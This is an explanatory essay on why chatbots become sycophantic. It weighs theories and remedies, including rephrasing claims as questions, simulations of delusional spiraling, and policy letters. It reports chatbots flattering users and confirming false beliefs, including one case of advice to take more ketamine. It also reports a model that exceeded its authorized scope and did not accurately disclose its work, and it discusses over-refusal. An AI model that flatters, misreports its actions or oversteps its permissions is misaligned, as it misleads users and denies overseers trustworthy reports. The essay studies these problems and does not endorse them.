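### Reflecting someone's views is not the same as agreeing too much

If the candle seller distrusts government and asks a chatbot to explain small-business taxes, a chatbot that knows about this distrust might describe a tax cut instead of a subsidy. It would be reflecting the seller's politics without endorsing a false claim or praising the shop.

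Jain and colleagues measured this separately. They asked two models to explain one possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without a student's conversations as background. The students then rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own views.

The background made no significant difference on average, but it did when a model could infer the student's politics. A very accurate understanding of those politics raised the rating by between a quarter and half a point, compared with no understanding. Excessive agreement with students' behavior showed no such link to how well the model understood them.

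This is the best-supported part of the mirror theory. A chatbot needs information about your politics to reflect them, but it can tell you that you were right in a quarrel without knowing anything else about you. Reflecting someone's views can be useful, for instance when a vegetarian asks for recipes. In politics, the danger is that the user never learns that someone else would have been given a different explanation.

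### What "it learned this from users" gets right

A user's message affects only the current conversation and, if the product stores a note, that user's later ones. Other people's chatbots don't change until the company trains a new version on users' reactions and releases it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT by May 2025, according to its account of the flattery problem, quoted by Willison.

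The timing of a change is a clue to its cause. If a chatbot becomes more flattering during a conversation, the conversation itself is a likely cause. If it opens new chats with compliments, but stops when memory is off, the stored notes are a likely cause. If thousands of people notice the same change on the same day, the company has probably changed the model or its system prompt.

Users are at most indirectly responsible for the compliments a chatbot gives other people. The company decides how much weight to give users' clicks, and one person's clicks are a tiny part of the total.

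Flattery can also reach a model from other chatbots. Yang and colleagues studied open models whose supervised fine-tuning data came largely from more advanced models that had already gone through preference training. User ratings of one company's chatbot might help make its answers more flattering, and those answers might then train a second model that its own users have never rated. The researchers acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. This weakens their case against preference training as the explanation, because some of the agreement in the fine-tuning data may have started with raters.

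### What can users change?

The user's wording makes a measurable difference. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) rewrote 40 debatable questions as matching statements for *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. For example, they turned "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" into a plain claim that it is, a statement of belief and a statement of conviction. They sent the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two AI graders scored the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar behavior.

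Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to the other versions averaged 24 percentage points higher. Replies were more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain, and when the prompt said "I believe" rather than "the user believes."

The researchers then tested ways to reduce sycophancy in replies to statements. On their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophancy, ordinary replies scored 1.13. Telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered the score to 0.51. Telling it to turn the statement into a question before answering lowered it to 0.16, and having a separate model rewrite the statement as a question lowered it to −0.55.

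For the candle seller, that means asking "Will this shop break even in the first month?" instead of announcing that it will. This is easy to do and works better than the instruction many people would try first. But part of the improvement comes from how the graders scored the replies. A question contains no position for the chatbot to agree with, so the reply can hardly score high for excessive agreement. The topics also had no clear right answers, so the study can't show whether the replies to questions were more accurate.

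Sounding willing to hear bad news may also help. Across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested without any background, inappropriate agreement averaged 34% when the user seemed closed to criticism and 14% when the user welcomed it. That gap is much larger than the average effect of a profile. But the researchers wrote different messages for the two groups, so they didn't show that adding "please be critical" to a given message would have the same effect.

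There is less evidence about settings. When Ibrahim and colleagues used system prompts instead of training to make three models warmer, accuracy often fell, though less consistently than with training. When the user also stated a wrong belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another. Someone who chooses a friendly personality, or writes a custom instruction asking for encouragement, may also get less accurate answers. Choosing a colder personality may not improve accuracy, because training GPT-4o to be colder barely changed its accuracy.

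Turning memory off should remove any effect of a stored profile, but none of these studies tested this in a commercial product. According to Penn State, the researchers who ran the 38-student study suggest giving people more control over how models use personal information. That would at least let someone use a chatbot's memory for recipes but not for a question about a quarrel.

Chatbots are more likely to give in on some subjects, however the user asks about them. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of 500 medical questions, sycophancy varied more from question to question than from model to model. Models gave in on 16.6% of questions about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% in the other categories. A patient may therefore gain more from checking answers of that kind with a doctor than from switching to a less sycophantic chatbot.

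## What happens to debate about safety when people blame the wrong cause?

A user with a wrong theory of why chatbots flatter people might waste an evening on custom instructions that don't help. Wrong theories can do more damage in public debate, because each one suggests a remedy, and a company or legislature might adopt a remedy that doesn't reduce the flattery.

| Explanation | Remedy it suggests | What the evidence predicts | What would stay the same |
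|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and refusal training | Remove filters and train fewer refusals | Fewer refusals and blocked answers, and possibly fewer vague ones | Praise and false confirmations, which models learn from sample answers and rewards |
| A business decision | Stop choosing models by clicks and return visits | Less pressure toward flattery; it might have stopped the April 2025 update | Agreement learned from sample answers, and people's liking for it |
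| Raters' preferences | Instruct raters better, or penalize agreement in the reward | Less agreement added by preference training, if the developer can detect it | Agreement the model had already learned, and any that the detector misses |
| The user's influence | Ask neutral questions, edit memory, warn users | Less sycophancy in that person's own chats | The model's behavior with everyone else |

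Needless refusals are still worth removing, and OpenAI's safe-completion training suggests that a company can do so without making the model much less safe. But campaigning for fewer filters probably won't stop ChatGPT from calling a candle shop an inspired idea, because OpenAI could remove all the filters people object to and still reward the model for praise.

The claim that people back the wrong policy because they hold the wrong theory is an inference. Li, Kim and Lou found that laypeople's theories shaped how they used chatbots, and *The Siren Song of LLMs* reports that explanations influence whom users blame, but someone who blames a company does not necessarily support a law. Wu's count of #keep4o posts includes both complaints about safety measures and demands to reverse them. It can't show that the complaints led to the demands, since some people may have disliked the new model first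 and looked for something to blame afterwards.

An experiment could directly test whether the cause people blame affects which laws they support. Researchers would show people the gushing reply to the candle seller, tell each randomly chosen group that it came from a filter, a growth target or raters' votes, and then ask which laws they supported.

### Three things people call safety

People use "safety" for at least three aims. The first is for chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for instructions to make a poison. The second is for chatbots to protect users in distress, such as someone who hasn't slept for days and believes the neighbors are sending messages through the radio. The third is for chatbots to tell people the truth, which is what the candle seller needs.

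These aims call for different behavior. Refusing to talk would do little to protect the sleepless user, who needs a chatbot that kindly expresses doubt about the radio messages. A filter for violent or sexual content would not block a reply confirming that the messages are real.

Developers test for these things separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model from September 2026, has separate sections on safe completions, simulated mental-health conversations, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deceiving users. Developers can also adjust refusals separately. OpenAI says it trained the model so that the company can make it refuse more requests that could serve either good or bad purposes when they come from users it flags as potentially high-risk.

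The nearest evidence on how stricter or looser refusals affect flattery comes from Ibrahim and colleagues. Their warmer models flattered people more but refused harmful requests about as often as before. This doesn't show what happens to flattery when refusals themselves become stricter or looser.

Reducing flattery can feel like a new restriction. Suppose ChatGPT has praised the candle seller's ideas for a year and then, after an update, starts asking about the rent. The seller has lost something they enjoyed without being asked, and OpenAI calls the change a safety improvement, so it looks to them very much like a filter.

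Something similar happened when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI had made the new model less effusive. Many protesters called it cold, and some demanded that OpenAI stop interfering with the model's behavior. However, one small study found that newer OpenAI models were no less empathetic than older ones and were better at noticing a crisis.

OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers, but by September 2025 it was moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model. A subscriber who wanted the model's sympathetic replies on a bad day could therefore still lose access to GPT-4o in the conversations that mattered most to them.

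Those users were right that this was a safety measure. But ending it would have returned emotional conversations to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already had to correct for flattery. Removing this safety measure would therefore probably have led to more agreement, while the filter theory predicts less.

Other demands concern only the subjects a chatbot will discuss. OpenAI put an adult mode for ChatGPT on hold "indefinitely," according to a report in The Verge listed by the website AI Apps for Authors. An adult mode would let ChatGPT write erotica, but it would not obviously make the chatbot more honest about a business plan.

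### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

When a company withholds a model "over safety", the phrase can mean any of these things, or something else. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks without human help. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, gives the company's reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short in staying within its authorized scope and in "how it communicates back to the user" about its work.

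The Wall Street Journal reported that internal tests had also found more deception in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the previous model. In some cases the new model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

Neither Jain's remarks nor the Journal's findings, as Reuters relays them, concern sycophancy, though the misreporting Jain describes could be related to it. A model that reports an unfinished job as finished may be telling the user what they hoped to hear, and training that rewards a model for satisfying users would encourage this as well as flattery. But a model could also misreport its work to hide that it had exceeded its permissions, and Jain's description fits either case.

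The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI will cancel a launch because of how a model behaves. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a possible reason to cancel a launch too. We can't tell from this case whether it would keep that promise for a model that was obedient and truthful about its actions but told everyone their ideas were brilliant.

It is also a poor example of safety as a removable outer layer. OpenAI says the alignment improvements in the earlier GPT-6 Astra ranged from choosing pretraining data to grading answers during reinforcement learning.

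### When agreement itself is the danger

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts his case as an example of "delusional spiraling," in which long conversations with a chatbot leave someone highly confident of an outlandish belief. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, and press reports link serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

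Case reports can't show whether the chatbot's agreement caused the delusion. Chandra and colleagues therefore built a mathematical model of a conversation about two competing claims, only one of which is true. The user starts out giving each claim a 50% chance. Every round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the claims. The more strongly they believe it, the more likely they are to voice it.
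2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot mentions one piece. An impartial reply picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the claim the user just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

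The researchers use π for the probability that a reply is sycophantic.

Each reply multiplies the user's odds on the claim it supports by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). One misleading reply takes the user from 50% to 60% confidence in the false claim, and a second takes them to 69%. This makes the user more likely to state the false claim, so a sycophantic chatbot is more likely to support it again. Once misleading replies outnumber the others by 12, the user is more than 99% sure of the false claim. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

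An impartial chatbot hardly ever causes one. Even in an endless conversation, the chance that misleading pieces of evidence would ever outnumber accurate ones by 12 is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When only one reply in ten was sycophantic (π = 0.1), catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half the simulated users ended up deluded, because the chatbot reinforced whichever claim they voiced first. A chatbot that made things up at random also misled users, but less often, because its falsehoods didn't follow their beliefs and so didn't create a feedback loop.

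The team then tried two remedies, one of which was to limit the chatbot to true evidence. This reduced the number of spirals but did not end them, because the chatbot could still choose which truth to tell. When the user voices the false claim, a piece of evidence picked at random would support it 40% of the time. The chatbot has two pieces to choose from, so the chance that at least one supports the claim is 64% (1 − 0.6²). A user can therefore hear mostly support for a false belief even when everything the chatbot says is true.

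The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so that the user estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the chatbot agreed so often that users could tell it was sycophantic. With both remedies together, the risk still rose with sycophancy. Warned users were misled more often by a chatbot that selected true evidence than by one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to notice.

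Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiraling.

The rates in these simulations aren't forecasts, because Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numbers rather than measuring them. Their rough estimate of real chatbots' sycophancy, 50% to 70%, comes from SycEval, which tests whether models give in when someone disputes a fact, not how often they slant evidence in a long conversation. They also regard their ideal reasoner as the upper limit of how well a person could resist. That may be true inside the conversation, but the simulated user can't consult friends or a search engine, and either could break the loop.

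Still, the model shows why researchers treat sycophancy as a safety problem. A conversation can do serious harm even if the user isn't gullible and refusal training would prevent none of the replies.

### What officials assume about the cause

Officials in the United States have complained about both biased and flattering chatbots, and they assume different causes.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what he called "woke AI." Its purpose clause concerns ideological biases or social agendas "built into AI models" (George Mason University, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, Executive Order 14319*, 2025). The order gives the example of a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other races (Federal Register, 2025). It covers only models the federal government buys, and it mainly requires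 developers not to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*).

The order is therefore based on the assumption that developers put the bias there on purpose. Refusal training or a hidden instruction can produce such a double standard, so somebody's decision may well have caused the refusal to make those images, even if nobody intended the double standard.

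A rule about intentional bias does not fit flattery well. Suppose a chatbot tells a left-wing user that a tax increase would help the economy and tells a right-wing user that a tax cut would. Both users get a slanted answer, but nobody has encoded a partisan judgment, and an official who tests the chatbot without revealing any political views may find it balanced.

The government's later instructions leave some room to deal with this. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to carry out the order. A procurement letter from the Department of Energy (May 2026) then described two principles that agencies must enforce when they buy language models: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An agency could reasonably test for sycophancy under truth-seeking by having testers state mistaken opinions before they ask their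 questions.

Officials worried about flattery more often blame training or business motives. According to Chandra and colleagues, Senator Amy Klobuchar said at a Senate hearing in October 2025 that chatbots "are frequently designed to tell users what they want to hear." "Designed" suggests a deliberate choice, but a company can get the same result unintentionally by rewarding approval in training.

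The most detailed official account of the cause is a letter that 42 attorneys general from both parties sent to 13 AI companies on December 9, 2025 (Attorneys General, 2025; Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). They write that giving RLHF too much influence, for example by rewarding thumbs-up clicks, can make a model sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer." They cite Sharma and colleagues and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update.

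Elsewhere in the letter, the attorneys general call sycophantic outputs "dark patterns," a term for designs that manipulate people, and mention manipulation to increase retention. They also want companies to separate revenue from decisions about model safety. So they blame both training and business, which are compatible explanations.

Their definition of sycophancy also includes a theory of its cause. They say a sycophantic model "single-mindedly pursues human approval" and may exploit "quirks in the human evaluators." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on OpenAI uses almost the same wording. Taken literally, this wording would exclude a chatbot that flatters people because its sample answers were full of compliments or because its system prompt calls for enthusiasm.

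Some of the letter's 16 demands depend on the cause, and others don't:

- **Training for raters:** Companies should teach everyone who provides RLHF feedback about sycophancy. This could help with paid raters, but no company can train every ChatGPT user who clicks a thumbs-up button. It also wouldn't change the sample answers used in supervised fine-tuning.
- **Warnings:** A notice about potentially harmful outputs should stay on the same screen where people type. The simulations suggest that warnings about sycophancy would reduce the number of spirals without ending them, and a general notice about harmful outputs may do less.
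- **Tests, audits and recalls:** These could work whatever the cause, provided the tests measure flattery as well as dangerous content.
- **Disclosure:** After detecting sycophantic outputs, companies should publish the "specific, documented changes to training data, fine-tuning, and evaluation frameworks." This would help outsiders find out which explanation is right.

The letter also mixes different meanings of safety. The attorneys general count any false or misleading answer as a "delusional output," including one in which a chatbot presents itself as human. They discuss these outputs alongside cases of chatbots grooming children or encouraging drug use. A company could satisfy the demands about children by making its chatbot refuse more requests, and the chatbot could still confirm adults' false beliefs.

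Existing legal duties often apply whatever caused a chatbot's harmful answer. In their letter, the attorneys general cite duties to warn customers of risks and to avoid marketing defective products or engaging in deceptive practices. They also cite a Maryland law that bars companies from encouraging children to act against their own best interests, and Vermont's duty of care toward children online. As the letter describes them, none of these duties depends on whether raters, a growth target or a system prompt caused a harmful answer. The cause matters more when a court or regulator has to decide what the company must change.

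### When the wrong cause may not matter

A tenant may blame the boiler for a cold apartment when the real cause is a broken window. The tenant still has a valid complaint, and the landlord still has to fix the problem.

Many complaints about chatbots are valid even if the user misunderstands the cause. One user blamed a new content filter when GPT-4.1 suddenly refused to repeat articles about Israel's image. A filter probably wasn't the cause, but the user was right that something had changed without notice. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their boyfriend and gets only questions in return can fairly call that paternalistic without knowing how the company caused it.

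Complaints about commercial power don't depend on a correct theory of training either. People who relied on GPT-4o lost it because a company decided to remove it. They might reasonably want advance notice, a choice of models or a way to appeal, even if they were wrong about why its replacement seemed cold.

Companies also withhold much of the information people would need to correct their theories, such as how heavily they weight users' clicks. Even OpenAI changed its explanation of GPT-4o's flattery within days, so it seems unreasonable to expect Reddit users to do better.

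This is a good defense of the people who complain, and of demands for notice, choice and independent audits. It works less well for demands that depend on the cause, because a company can meet a demand based on the wrong cause without fixing the problem. OpenAI could relax its refusals, take credit for listening to users and still select models for their approval ratings. Blaming only users also excuses the company, since it implies that no training decision needs to change.

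Identifying the right cause matters most when someone proposes to remove a protection. People who want distressed users' conversations to stay with the model those users chose may have a sound argument about autonomy, but they should make it openly, because there is no good evidence that the change would also make the chatbot more honest.

### Which tradeoffs have researchers measured?

People arguing about guardrails often assume that a company must give up one benefit to get another. Researchers have measured some of these supposed tradeoffs, but others are mostly assumption.

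| Supposed tradeoff | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer refusals make a chatbot less safe | Measured, and partly avoidable: reviewers found OpenAI's safe-completion model more helpful than a refusal-trained one and about as safe |
| Training for warmth costs accuracy | Measured in five models, though the training also taught them to validate people |
| Less agreement drives users away | Partly measured: people said they were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side, and OpenAI employees reported more return visits for one flattering version |
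| More refusal training means more flattery | Assumed: no direct test |
| Less flattery means less empathy | Mostly assumed: the study of newer OpenAI models didn't vary flattery |
| Protecting distressed users makes chatbots worse for everyone else | Mostly assumed: protesters report it, but their posts don't show how often safety measures affect ordinary conversations |

A company could offer a friendly chatbot that corrects the candle seller's sum and suggests selling online first. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues didn't have that option, so the evidence on losing users is incomplete.

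OpenAI could test the link between refusals and flattery fairly easily, because it can already make GPT-6 Astra's refusals stricter. It could give the model the same harmless questions at the ordinary and stricter settings, and count flattering answers separately from refusals and evasive answers. If flattery stayed the same, loosening the refusal setting would probably not fix it. If flattery rose at the stricter setting, people who blame refusal training would have their first direct evidence.
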